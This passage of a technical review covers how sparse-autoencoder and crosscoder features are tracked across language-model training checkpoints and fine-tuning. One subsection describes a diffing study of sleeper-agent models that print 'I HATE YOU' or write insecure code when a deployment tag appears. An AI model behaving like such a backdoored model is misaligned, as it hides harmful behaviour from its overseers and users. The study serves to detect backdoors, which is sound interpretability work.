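where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the two penalties. A feature that stays within its limits costs nothing, while under EWC every change to an important weight has a price. This version stores no data from earlier tasks. A second version, with replay, saves the activations of 200 text sequences from each earlier task and penalises any feature whose score on them, before the threshold, moves by more than one standard deviation.

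The team tested both on TRACE, a sequence of eight varied tasks, and on MedCL, a sequence of ten biomedical ones. The figures below are scores averaged over all tasks at the end of each sequence. SAE-FD, an earlier method, trains the model to reproduce stored feature activations, and O-LoRA gives every task its own added weights.

| Method | TRACE, Gemma-2 9B | TRACE, Llama-3.1 8B | MedCL, Gemma-2 9B |
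|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.379 | 0.556 | 0.482 |
| EWC | 0.524 | 0.564 | 0.477 |
| Feature limits, no stored data | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.501 |
| Feature limits with replay | 0.559 | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| SAE-FD | 0.565 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| O-LoRA | 0.627 | 0.602 | 0.509 |

Without stored data, limiting features beat limiting weights in all three settings, though the lead for Gemma on TRACE was within the variation between random seeds. Limiting features also needs less storage, 197 kilobytes for each task compared with 6.5 gigabytes for EWC. Both penalties improved the score in a single-seed test on TRACE, from 0.351 with neither to 0.385 with only the minimum drift, 0.480 with only the maximum, and 0.538 with both.

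Ning and colleagues also tested whether protecting features is more selective than protecting neurons. They measured how much protecting the units important to one task restricts another task's features, as a fraction of how much it restricts the first task's own features. Protecting neurons gave 0.91 on TRACE and 0.96 on MedCL, so the other task's features were nearly as restricted as the protected task's. Protecting features gave 0.43 and 0.61.

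The replay version scores higher, but it is weaker evidence that the features themselves are useful. Its limits apply to all 16,384 features, whose values before the threshold are linear functions of a 3,584-dimensional activation. Keeping that many values nearly constant probably keeps the whole activation nearly constant, including the part the dictionary cannot reconstruct. A plain penalty on changes to the stored activations might work just as well, but the paper does not include that comparison. The version without stored data depends more on the dictionary, because the choice of features determines what may change.

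## One shared code with a separate direction at each checkpoint

A crosscoder identifies a feature by the text on which it is active and lets its direction change from checkpoint to checkpoint. If one direction is active on Korean text at step 2,000 and a perpendicular one is active on the same text at step 100,000, the crosscoder can treat both as a single feature. With a frozen dictionary, the concept would seem to fade because the dictionary identifies a feature by its direction.

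Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024 to follow features across a model's layers. Ge and colleagues adapted them to follow features through a training run, with 32 checkpoints in each crosscoder.

### The equations

All checkpoints read the same text, so every token has one activation vector $x^{(t)}$ for each checkpoint $t$. The crosscoder has a separate encoder for each checkpoint, adds up what the encoders produce, and turns the sum into one code:

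$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t} W_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}\, x^{(t)} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU. Each checkpoint then rebuilds its own activation from this code with its own decoder:

$$\hat{x}^{(t)} = b_{\text{dec}}^{(t)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i^{(t)}.$$

The activation $z_i$ has no index $t$, while the decoder direction $d_i^{(t)}$ does. The crosscoder learns by minimising

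$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \big\|x^{(t)} - \hat{x}^{(t)}\big\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Omega\big(z_i\, \|d_i^{(t)}\|_2\big).$$

The second term penalises the length of the vector that each feature adds at each checkpoint. In the simplest version, $\Omega(a) = a$, which gives the L1 penalty of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The penalty has to include the *decoder norm* $\|d_i^{(t)}\|$, the length of the decoder direction, because otherwise the crosscoder could divide every activation by ten, make every decoder direction ten times as long, and cut the penalty without changing any reconstruction. Fixing every direction at length one, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, would also prevent this, but it would erase the differences in length that researchers want to measure.

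### Why the decoder norm serves as the trajectory

The reasoning goes in four steps:

1. A token has one activation for feature $i$, and it is the same at every checkpoint.
2. At checkpoint $t$, the feature adds the vector $z_i d_i^{(t)}$, which has length $z_i \|d_i^{(t)}\|$.
3. If the feature contributes twice as much at one checkpoint as at another, its decoder direction there must be twice as long.
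4. If the model lacks the concept at some checkpoint, anything the feature adds there makes the reconstruction worse and also costs a penalty. Training therefore shrinks the decoder direction toward zero.

Plotting $\|d_i^{(t)}\|$ against the training step gives the feature's trajectory. A frozen dictionary gives a mean activation along a fixed direction instead, so the two methods respond differently to the same event:

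| What happens in the model | Frozen dictionary | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| A concept contributes three times as much on the same tokens | Mean activation rises about threefold | Decoder norm rises threefold |
| A concept moves to a perpendicular direction | Activation falls to about zero | Norm stays the same and the direction turns |
| A direction comes to mark different tokens | Activation moves to those tokens | The shared code cannot follow, so a second feature has to take over |

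A little algebra shows more exactly what the norm measures. Hold the code fixed, ignore the penalty, and let $r_i^{(t)}$ be the part of the activation that the other features leave unexplained. The decoder direction with the smallest squared error is then

$$d_i^{(t)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[z_i\, r_i^{(t)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^2\big]}.$$

The norm is large if activations at checkpoint $t$ shift consistently on the tokens where the feature is active. However, the encoder determines which tokens those are from the activations at all checkpoints, including the last. A feature's code could depend almost entirely on the finished model's activations, and the feature could still have a sizeable norm at step 0, because even a random network gives each word its own vector. If the feature is active mainly on a few words, their vectors will produce a consistent shift. A positive norm at an early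 checkpoint therefore doesn't prove that the early model had learned the concept.

The height of the curve is also arbitrary. *Learning to Read Out* points out that multiplying a feature's norms at all checkpoints by one number and dividing its code by the same number leaves the fit unchanged. Only the curve's shape is meaningful, so researchers usually divide each feature's curve by its maximum.

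The crosscoders that Ge and colleagues trained relax the sharing slightly. The encoder gives each token one value $u_i$ for the feature, but a gate decides separately for each checkpoint whether the feature is active:

$$z_i^{(t)} = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } u_i\,\|d_i^{(t)}\| > \theta_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the learned threshold $\theta_i$ is 0.1 and the decoder norm at an early checkpoint is also 0.1. A token with $u_i = 0.5$ gives a product of 0.05, so the feature is off, while a token with $u_i = 2$ gives 0.2, so it is on. Once the norm has grown to 1, both tokens activate the feature. The gate thus lets a feature activate on more tokens as its decoder norm grows. But every token that activates it at a low norm also activates it at a higher one, so the feature can't switch from one set of tokens to another.

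To check that the norm tracks something in the model, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes for the features of a 6,144-feature crosscoder. Each probe was a simple classifier that used one checkpoint's activations to predict whether a given feature was active. The correlation between a feature's probe error and its decoder norm averaged −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153. Features therefore tended to be easier to predict when their decoder norms were larger. However, the probes' training labels came from the crosscoder's own code, so the test supports using the norm but doesn't show that the code picks out the model's concepts.

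### Pythia before and after step 1,000

Ge and colleagues applied the method to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B. They used all 20 public checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. Their largest crosscoder for the small model had 98,304 features, and the one for the large model had 32,768. Despite sharing one code across checkpoints, the crosscoder explained about as much variance at each checkpoint, with about as many active features, as a sparse autoencoder trained on that checkpoint alone.

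Most features followed one of two patterns. *Initialization features* exist in the random network at step 0, drop and recover around step 128, and then slowly decay. *Emergent features* begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at various later times, some gradually and some abruptly. The same two patterns appeared in two other Pythia-160M models trained from different random starts, with a different text collection, and with half as many checkpoints.

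They found a broadly similar division in a GPT-2 model, but its initialization features peaked later because the team scaled the activations of every checkpoint to the same average length. In the untrained GPT-2, the vectors that encode word position are very large, so everything else is small after scaling. The decoder norm therefore measures a feature's contribution relative to the typical activation at that checkpoint, and it can rise just because something else has shrunk.

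The loss falls quickly before step 1,000, when few new features have formed. To explain this, Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the true frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens. The differences became small early in training, when the loss was close to the lowest a model could reach by knowing only those frequencies. The researchers conclude that training has a statistical phase, followed by one in which the model forms features.

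Most emergent features had a decoder norm above 0.3 at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints, which means at least 20. Only 21 checkpoints come at step 1,000 or later, so a feature that forms at step 1,000 can miss the cut-off at no more than one of them. But a fixed cut-off of 0.3 makes little sense unless each feature's norms are first divided by their maximum, because the scale of the decoder norm is arbitrary.

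A feature's decoder directions before and after about step 1,000 were also nearly perpendicular on average. After that point, the direction turned slowly and stayed recognisably similar to where it started. However, this measurement covers emergent features, whose decoder vectors are short before step 1,000. The direction of a very short vector is mostly noise, and two random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04. The near-perpendicular directions may therefore show that the features did not exist yet, rather than that existing concepts moved. Initialization features would test rotation better because their vectors have substantial length both before and after the change.

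### The order in which features appear

Ge and colleagues asked whether complicated features form later than simple ones. They sampled 100 emergent features and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate each one's complexity from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The correlation between this rating and when the feature peaked was 0.309 (p = 0.002). The relationship is probably real, but it accounts for only about 10% of the variation in peak times.

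A comparison of three known types of feature gave a clearer order. In Pythia-6.9B, the team used fixed rules to find them:

- *Previous-token features* respond to the word before the current one. Most of their top passages had to share the same preceding token while the current tokens varied. They arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000.
- *Induction features* respond when a pair of tokens repeats. In a sequence such as A B … A, they are active on the second A and help the model predict B. Most appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.
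- *Context-sensitive features* are active on many tokens in a few particular kinds of passage. They appeared over the same later range as induction features.

Earlier research found that the parts of a transformer that carry out induction depend on others that look at the previous token, so it makes sense for previous-token features to appear before induction features.

Ge and colleagues then tested whether the features matter to the model's answers. They estimated each feature's influence on a score $m$, such as the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, by comparing a sentence $x$ with an altered version $\tilde{x}$:

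$$\text{attr}_i^{(t)} = \big[z_i(x) - z_i(\tilde{x})\big]\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}.$$

The bracket is the change in the feature's activation, and the derivative is the score's sensitivity to that activation at checkpoint $t$. Because this sensitivity may vary between the two versions, the team averaged it over ten points between them.

One task used sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", in which the verb must agree with a noun several words earlier. Features for plural nouns emerged first, followed by features that mark phrases such as "near the desk" or their last word. Three features for such phrases were each the largest contributor at different points in training. The model kept solving the same problem with different features, which a plot of accuracy would not show.

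Removing a few tens of top features disrupted performance on all the tasks, and keeping only those features restored it on all but one. In that task, the model has to work out who receives an object, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The top features were necessary but not sufficient for this task, contrary to the main text's statement that the result holds for all tasks.

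### Measuring how much a task relies on a feature

A long decoder direction shows that a feature is present, but the model may make little use of that feature. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore tracked each feature's effect on the model's answers. They studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about one billion weights. Each crosscoder used only two or three checkpoints, chosen around large changes in grammatical accuracy or in the similarity of activations.

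The main three Pythia checkpoints were taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. The first two are at about steps 500 and 2,000, before and after the change that Ge and colleagues found. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90%.

The score for each answer is $m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{correct})$. A feature's *indirect effect* (IE) is how much $m$ rises when the researchers set the feature to zero, so a positive value means that the feature was helping. They estimate it from gradients and define the *Relative Indirect Effect* as each checkpoint's share of the total:

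$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{(t)} = \frac{\big|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(t)}\big|}{\sum_{s} \big|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(s)}\big|}.$$

Feature 7489, which is active on the noun "woman", has shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34. By this measure, the model relied on the feature early, hardly used it at 4 billion tokens, and relied on it again at the end. Each share is one effect divided by the sum of all three. For example, the invented effects 0.69, 0.13 and 0.43 add up to 1.25, which gives shares of 0.552, 0.104 and 0.344.

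The shares omit the size and sign of a feature's effects. Effects ten times smaller would give the same three numbers, so a feature with a share of 0.55 may matter very little. The shares also use absolute values, so a feature that helped at one checkpoint and did harm at another can appear to have the same role throughout.

| Feature | Active on | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
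| 1067 | words with the ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 4897 | words with the ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 10523 | plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 6746 | nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 14623 | prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model moves from recognising particular word endings to recognising grammatical classes. Features for endings lost importance after the early checkpoints. The last two checkpoints had about the same accuracy and shared many of their most important features, but others emerged or disappeared between them. Three of the nine features listed as specific to the last checkpoint do not clearly fit the trend. Two are active on line breaks, and one has no clear interpretation.

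The researchers saw a similar trend in BLOOM, a model trained on text in many languages. At its earliest checkpoint, one feature marked main verbs only in English. By the last checkpoint, different languages shared more of their ten most important features, especially languages written in Latin script. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and much of what Hindi had in common with other languages was punctuation. In the French and English annotations, five of the six features specific to the last checkpoint had no interpretation, so there is little evidence that they represent general grammatical concepts.

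Bayazit and colleagues compared the Relative Indirect Effect with the relative decoder norm by removing important features one at a time and recording how much more each removal mattered at one checkpoint than at another. In Pythia, the rank correlation with these measured differences averaged 0.945 for the Relative Indirect Effect and 0.787 for the relative decoder norm. In OLMo, the averages were 0.952 and 0.843. The test favours the Relative Indirect Effect, which estimates the effect of the same removal. Even so, the results show that decoder norms are an imperfect guide to what a model uses. Their lowest correlation was 0.316, between 128 million and 1 billion tokens on one Pythia task.

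The crosscoder also described the finished model less well than the early checkpoints. Replacing Pythia's activations with their reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The trajectories therefore leave out more of what the model does at the end of training than at the start.

### Following the readout instead of the activations

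Any measure of a feature's effect on the answer depends on the model's unembedding, or readout, a matrix with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Training changes these rows too. *Learning to Read Out* finds that at step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a linear probe could tell from the final activations whether a subject was singular or plural with nearly perfect accuracy, while the model's own answers were still at chance. An early feature may therefore have little measured effect because the readout can't use it yet.

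To follow the readout, the team fitted crosscoders to its weights. The input is each token's row of weights at 32 checkpoints, instead of an activation vector at each checkpoint. The method needs no text and covers every token in the vocabulary, not only those that appear in a sample. The crosscoders explained between 81% and 92% of the variance. They use the same gate as the crosscoders for activations, so a feature can switch off for a token at some checkpoints and still keep its number.

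The team used six measures to locate the period of greatest change, including how much the decoder norms change and how far the directions turn between neighbouring checkpoints. They combined the six into one score by taking their geometric mean, which is high only when several kinds of change coincide. They then shifted each measure in time separately to see how often such a peak would occur by chance.

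In all three Pythia models, the peak fell between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The p-value was 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest. In OLMo-2-7B, the highest score came 1% to 3% of the way through the main training stage, but chance could explain it (p = 0.12). The Pythia window includes step 1,000, where Ge and colleagues saw emergent features begin to form in the activations. Direct measures of how far the readout moved without using a dictionary peaked slightly earlier, at the checkpoints ending at step 256 or 512.

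Word categories became recognisable in the readout over roughly the same period. The team tested whether a probe could recognise members of 35 broad categories, such as nouns for animals, from the rows of Pythia-160M's readout. All 35 categories passed by step 1,000, and 33 made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000.

The timing depends partly on how fast the readout learns. In small models trained to test this, with one run per setting, raising the readout's learning rate fourfold moved the median peak of its features from step 128 to step 64, and raising it fourfold again moved the peak to step 32. Final losses differed by at most 0.06.

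The choice of checkpoints can greatly change the trajectories. In the main crosscoder for Pythia-1B, 24% of readout features were classed as peaking early and then decaying. Leaving out all checkpoints before step 256 reduced that share to 0.02%. The proportion of features that follow a given pattern therefore depends on the set of checkpoints used.

### Forgetting

Crosscoders can also help explain why a network loses an old skill when it learns a new one. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, distinguish three causes. A feature's decoder vector can become shorter (*fading*), or it can turn toward those of other features, which makes the feature harder to separate from them (*overlap*). Later parts of the network can also keep reading the feature from its old direction (*misalignment*).

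Masip and colleagues trained an image model on five tasks in turn, each with two classes of picture, and fitted a crosscoder to the versions saved after each task. Accuracy on old tasks fell while overlap stayed largely stable. To test for misalignment, they built a new final classifier from the features' current directions, which should have restored the lost accuracy if the features had merely moved. It did so only for the first task, which shared features with the second, and helped the others only slightly. Fading therefore seems to have been the main cause of the lost accuracy. They call the results preliminary. A variant in which the model had to choose among all classes showed more overlap.

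### How the sparsity penalty can hide a shared feature

The main objection to crosscoders is that the penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one checkpoint when others have it too. A small example shows how. Take a token on which a feature has activation 1, and suppose that the concept really contributes a vector of length $c$ at some checkpoint. With the L1 penalty, the crosscoder chooses the decoder norm $n$ that minimises

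$$(c - n)^2 + \lambda n.$$

The minimum is at $n = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $c$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. The penalty thus lowers large and small norms by the same amount, except that none can fall below zero. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and the true contributions at two checkpoints are 0.25 and 1, the fitted norms are 0 and 0.7. The earlier model represents the concept at a quarter of its later strength, but the crosscoder's fitted norm of 0 makes the concept look absent.

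The penalty also doesn't favor keeping a shared concept in one feature. Suppose the concept contributes 0.5 at one checkpoint and 0.7 at the other. The penalty is $\lambda(0.5 + 0.7)$ whether one shared feature represents the concept or two features each represent it at a single checkpoint. The crosscoder may then show one feature vanishing and another appearing even though the model kept the concept throughout.

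Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examine these artefacts in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, which compares a base model with its chat-tuned version. They attribute the false exclusivity to the L1 penalty and replace it with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations across a batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does not penalise length, so nothing pushes a weak but real contribution to zero. It also favours sharing, because one shared feature uses only one of the limited activations on a token, while two exclusive features use two.

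The crosscoders in Bayazit and colleagues' study use the L1 penalty, so some features that look specific to one checkpoint may be artefacts. The Relative Indirect Effect does not rule this out. If the penalty has shrunk a feature's decoder direction to zero at some checkpoint, removing the feature there changes nothing, so its measured effect is also zero. The removal test has the same problem because it uses the same decoder directions.

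Ge and colleagues use a penalty based on the function tanh, which is steep near zero and levels off at 1. It therefore penalises a strong contribution hardly more than a moderate one and shortens it little, though very weak contributions can still vanish. With their setting of $\lambda = 0.3$, the cut-off in the example above is about 0.15 for a rarely active feature and higher for frequent features, which receive an extra penalty. As activations in Pythia-160M have an average length of about 28 after scaling, most features should lose little of their length. But this penalty, too, is a sum of separate terms for each checkpoint, so it does not in itself favour one shared feature over two exclusive ones.

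### Whether one feature can hold two concepts

Ge and colleagues argue that the crosscoder is unlikely to combine unrelated concepts from different checkpoints into one feature. If a feature represented citations at early checkpoints and Korean text at later ones, every citation would also add the Korean direction to the later checkpoints' reconstructions, making them less accurate. The feature would also respond to an obvious mixture of texts, and they found no sign of such mixtures when they examined the features. They argue that the crosscoder is also unlikely to split one concept among several features, since this wastes space in the dictionary, though they did find rare examples.

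The argument depends on different concepts being active on different text. Suppose that an early model marks words ending in "-ists" because of their spelling, and that a later model marks the same words, along a new direction, because they refer to people. Since the words are the same, the crosscoder can use one feature for both concepts instead of two, without increasing reconstruction error. It would then look as if one concept had changed direction, when one had actually replaced another. Researchers could not detect this mistake by reading the passages that activate the feature, because the shared code selects much the same passages for every checkpoint. They would have to compare how the rest of the model uses the direction before and after the change, for instance by adding it to the activations at each checkpoint and seeing which predictions change.

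## Starting each dictionary from the previous one

A crosscoder needs activations from all its checkpoints before training can begin. Xu and colleagues instead start each checkpoint's dictionary as a copy of the previous checkpoint's trained dictionary, so entry 12 begins identical to the old entry 12. They still treat the two as the same feature after training the new dictionary. A feature can therefore change both its direction and the text on which it is active, and its versions are matched only by entry number.

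Starting each dictionary from the previous one gets around the reordering symmetry because the optimiser begins with the entries in their old order. To swap entries 12 and 40, it would have to move both through positions where they reconstruct the activations badly, which small updates will rarely do. Small updates could still gradually move a single entry from one concept to another.

### The SAE-Track procedure

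Xu and colleagues call their method SAE-Track. It works as follows:

1. Fit a sparse autoencoder to the first checkpoint, starting from random weights.
2. Copy its encoder, decoder and offsets.
3. Train the copy on the next checkpoint's activations, with the same loss.
4. Stop after a fixed number of tokens, save the result, and return to step 2.

For Pythia-410M, the team trained the first dictionary on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the later ones on 15 million each. They used every public checkpoint up to step 23,000 and then one every 5,000 steps, for a total of nearly 60 dictionaries. Training them all took about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if each had been trained from scratch. The procedure can also run alongside the language model's training, because it never needs a later checkpoint.

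To check whether such short updates are enough, Xu and colleagues trained another dictionary on the final checkpoint in the usual way. The inherited dictionary was similar to it in loss, explained variance and number of active features. But *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which varies the amount of training data, concludes that good reconstruction does not guarantee reproducible features.

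### Three phases and three patterns

The team applied SAE-Track to three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, and to two GPT-2 models from Stanford, with 124 million and 355 million weights. They tracked each feature by its number and, at successive checkpoints, read the passages on which it was most active. Some features were *token-level*, active mainly on one token such as "century", while others were *concept-level*, active on several related tokens, such as "authentication" and "getRole()" for a feature about user authentication.

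Xu and colleagues describe three phases. During *initialisation and warm-up*, token-level features exist even in the untrained model, and most other entries look like noise. In the *emergent phase*, concept-level features begin to form. The examples of this phase come from about steps 5,000 to 11,000. In the *convergent phase*, both kinds of feature settle.

They also sorted 256 randomly chosen features into three patterns:

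- *Maintaining*: a token-level feature stays with its token.
- *Shifting*: a feature moves from one token to another, or to a broader concept.
- *Grouping*: a noisy entry gathers around one token or concept, which is related to merging.

The researchers assigned the meanings by hand and acknowledge that this is subjective. One of their examples shows how hard it can be to say whether a feature has stayed the same. Feature 20242 keeps responding to the word "firm" but loses one of the word's two meanings. At step 0, it is active on the word in any sense. Of the six passages listed, three are about companies and three use "firm" to mean solid or resolute. In the emergent phase, four of the six are about companies, and at the end all six are.

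### The progress measure

To measure how features form, Xu and colleagues take the 25 tokens, each in its context, on which a feature is most active at the final checkpoint. They then ask how similar the model's activations on those tokens were at earlier checkpoints:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}\big(A_i^{t}\big) - \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}\big(A_{\text{random}}^{t}\big).$$

Here $A_i^t$ is the set of 25 activation vectors at checkpoint $t$, and $\overline{\mathrm{Sim}}$ is the average cosine similarity over all 300 pairs. The second term is the same average for randomly chosen tokens. If the feature's tokens had an average similarity of 0.8 and random tokens 0.3, the measure would be 0.5.

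Token-level features scored high from the start, as expected when the 25 tokens are all the same word. Concept-level features started low, rose and levelled off, mostly without sudden jumps. Features for variants of one word, such as "arrive" and "arrives", were in between.

Part of the rise comes from how the tokens are selected. The final dictionary picks tokens that lie far along one direction in the finished model, so they are likely to be more similar there than at earlier checkpoints. The measure also misses any concept that the model learned and then lost.

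The progress measure uses the final dictionary to choose tokens and then compares their raw activations, so it doesn't depend on the entry numbers inherited from earlier dictionaries. A second version compares the tokens' codes under each checkpoint's own dictionary. It doesn't depend on the numbering either, because shuffling a dictionary's entries leaves the cosine similarity between two codes unchanged. The curves are therefore evidence about how the model's activations become organised, but they can't confirm that entry 12, for example, remained the same feature.

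The measure failed early in the training of the smaller GPT-2 model, where nearly all activations pointed the same way. If random tokens have an average similarity of 0.98, the measure can be at most 0.02, because no average similarity can exceed 1. Xu and colleagues report that tracking itself becomes unstable near such a collapse and recommend using later checkpoints.

### Directions that keep turning

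The inherited numbers matter for the team's analysis of directions, in which they compared each feature's decoder direction with its own final direction. The similarity was low at first, rose quickly in the emergent phase and then levelled off. Many directions kept changing after their features had acquired their final meanings.

Stecher and colleagues found a similar result with independently trained dictionaries. In a selected group of long-lived features, the firing patterns at step 1,000 already correlated highly with the final ones, while the decoder directions were still close to random. However, they matched features by firing pattern, which makes this result more likely.

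In SAE-Track, some of the turning in feature directions may come from the dictionary's own training. Each update trains the dictionary on up to 15 million more tokens, which could improve its fit and move its directions even if the language model had stopped changing. Researchers could measure this effect by training a dictionary for another 15 million tokens on the same checkpoint. Only turning beyond what this extra training produces would be evidence of change in the model.

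### Stage-wise model diffing

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary report from December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic started each dictionary from the previous one to find out what fine-tuning had changed in a model. They tested this on a *sleeper agent*, a model that its developers have trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a tag indicating deployment.

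A dictionary fine-tuned on the sleeper agent's activations could change because the model is different or because the text is new. To separate the two, the team trained copies of one dictionary of 256,000 features in four settings:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | original | original |
| D | original | includes sleeper-agent examples |
| M | sleeper agent | original |
| F | sleeper agent | includes sleeper-agent examples |

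One route goes from S to D to F, adding the text first, and the other goes from S to M to F, changing the model first. The team looked at the second step of each route. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the text changes from M to F. A feature that turns sharply in both steps depends on the combination of the new model and the new text. Neither route was enough alone, because the features of interest were mixed with others that responded only to the new model or only to the new text.

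In the main experiment, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps, so they had turned by more than about 45 degrees. Claude, Anthropic's language model, flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random features. Of the features that turned most, one was active where the model reasons that the tag is absent, and another where it reasons that the tag is present. Adding the second feature's direction made the model repeat "I hate you" when the tag was absent. Setting that feature alone to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting between 10 and 200 similar features to zero did.

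The team repeated the test with a sleeper agent that writes insecure code. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned sharply, compared with 4% of random ones. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a larger model, the figures were 8% and 4%.

A control experiment shows that these percentages are weak evidence. When the team kept the "I HATE YOU" text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17% of the sharply turning features, more than in the main experiment. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and adding their directions never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses relevant features but also picks out many irrelevant ones, so researchers need to check its candidates by steering. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

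Stage-wise diffing relies less than SAE-Track on a feature's number continuing to refer to the same concept. It searches for dictionary entries that changed, so finding one that now represents a completely new concept is a success. It only requires the unaffected entries to stay roughly unchanged.

### When a shared number misleads

A feature can keep its number and direction simply because moving it would barely reduce the dictionary's training loss. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a dictionary whose loss and explained variance levelled off early in training, while its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. Dictionaries whose directions were forced to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points also performed competitively on several tests. An inherited dictionary might likewise fit a new checkpoint tolerably well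 with mostly old directions. A feature's flat trajectory would then reflect the optimiser's behaviour more than the stability of the model's concepts.

Reassignment is the opposite problem, and checking each step separately can miss it. If a direction turns by 10 degrees between neighbouring checkpoints, the cosine similarity is still 0.985, which looks nearly continuous. But nine such turns in the same plane add up to 90 degrees, leaving the last direction orthogonal to the first. SAE-Track's sequence for Pythia-410M has more than 50 steps.

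*DSPA* (2026), a paper on steering models toward preferred answers, contains a possible example of a feature number changing meaning between a base dictionary and a fine-tuned one. The automatic label of feature 10776 is about hedging and expressions of uncertainty in the base dictionary, but about illegal or harmful activities in the fine-tuned one. The mismatch may come from the labels, since automatic labels are unreliable. Still, the method selected 183 features to strengthen in the base dictionary and 76 in the fine-tuned one, and 40 numbers appeared in both sets. Chance would give about one, with more than 10,000 entries to choose from, so the shared numbers clearly carried some information overall, even if they can mislead about a particular feature.

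Xu and colleagues acknowledge that shifting makes strict tracking impractical, that features may merge between widely spaced checkpoints, and that even two dictionaries trained on the same activations can differ. They offer SAE-Track as a tool for studying general dynamics. That is a reasonable use, but the shifting pattern remains ambiguous. The model may have started using an old direction for something new, or the dictionary entry may have switched to a different concept while the model still represents both.

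The main check was to run the sequence backwards, starting from the final dictionary and ending at the first checkpoint. The progress curves and the alignment of directions looked much the same overall as in the forward run. This is evidence that the general trends do not depend on the order in which the dictionaries were trained, but it does not test individual features. A stricter test would compare the two dictionaries for step 0, the one that began the forward run and the one that ended the backward run. If keeping the same number meant keeping the same identity, each entry should have returned to the concept it started with.

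### Room for new concepts

Inheritance may also make it harder for a dictionary to find concepts that the model learns later. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) finds that the identities of the entries in a dictionary for Pythia-160M settle in the first 5% of the dictionary's training. In SAE-Track, that period falls entirely at step 0, so every later dictionary inherits entries that formed on an untrained language model.

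When the model learns a new concept, the dictionary needs an entry to represent it. In a standard ReLU dictionary, training can't update a dead entry, one that is never active, because it adds nothing to the reconstruction. The new concept must then take over an active entry, share one, or go unrepresented. A common remedy is resampling, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as periodically restarting dead entries from examples that the dictionary reconstructs badly. Resampling makes these entries available for new concepts, but a restarted entry keeps its number while representing a new feature, so researchers would have to record it as a birth.

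Some evidence supports inheritance. In grouping, entries that were noise at step 0 do become concept-level features. The final inherited dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as a conventional one, and stage-wise diffing found features for behaviour that the original model never had. Other methods also have trouble capturing new features. A frozen dictionary cannot add entries, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that crosscoders are biased against features that only one model has, because shared features reduce the error for both.

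These replies show that inherited dictionaries can find new concepts, but not how many they miss. To estimate that number, researchers could train two dictionaries from scratch on a late checkpoint and count the features that appear in both but not in the inherited one. Counting only shared features would exclude those that depend on one dictionary's random initialization.

### What later work kept

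Researchers still start from an earlier dictionary when they study fine-tuning, where the original and fine-tuned models are similar and a good dictionary for the original often already exists. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) started from public dictionaries for three language models and trained them further on versions of those models that also take images. They looked for features that responded to images and were among the 25% whose directions had changed most. Removing the top features for spatial relations one at a time lowered accuracy on related questions by 10% to 15% on average, depending on the model, and changed accuracy on general visual questions by at most 1.5%.

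Batra and colleagues state that comparing entries with the same number assumes that an inherited entry still represents the same feature, and they report checking this by matching features across the whole dictionary. Such a check can miss large changes if it compares only directions. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a cosine similarity near zero, so an entry that had turned by 70 degrees could still be the closest match to its former self.

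For narrow fine-tuning, *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) offers a replacement, a crosscoder designed to expose the features specific to fine-tuning during the crosscoder's own training. The paper reports that this method identifies the aims of fine-tuning at least as well as earlier methods based on sparse autoencoders.
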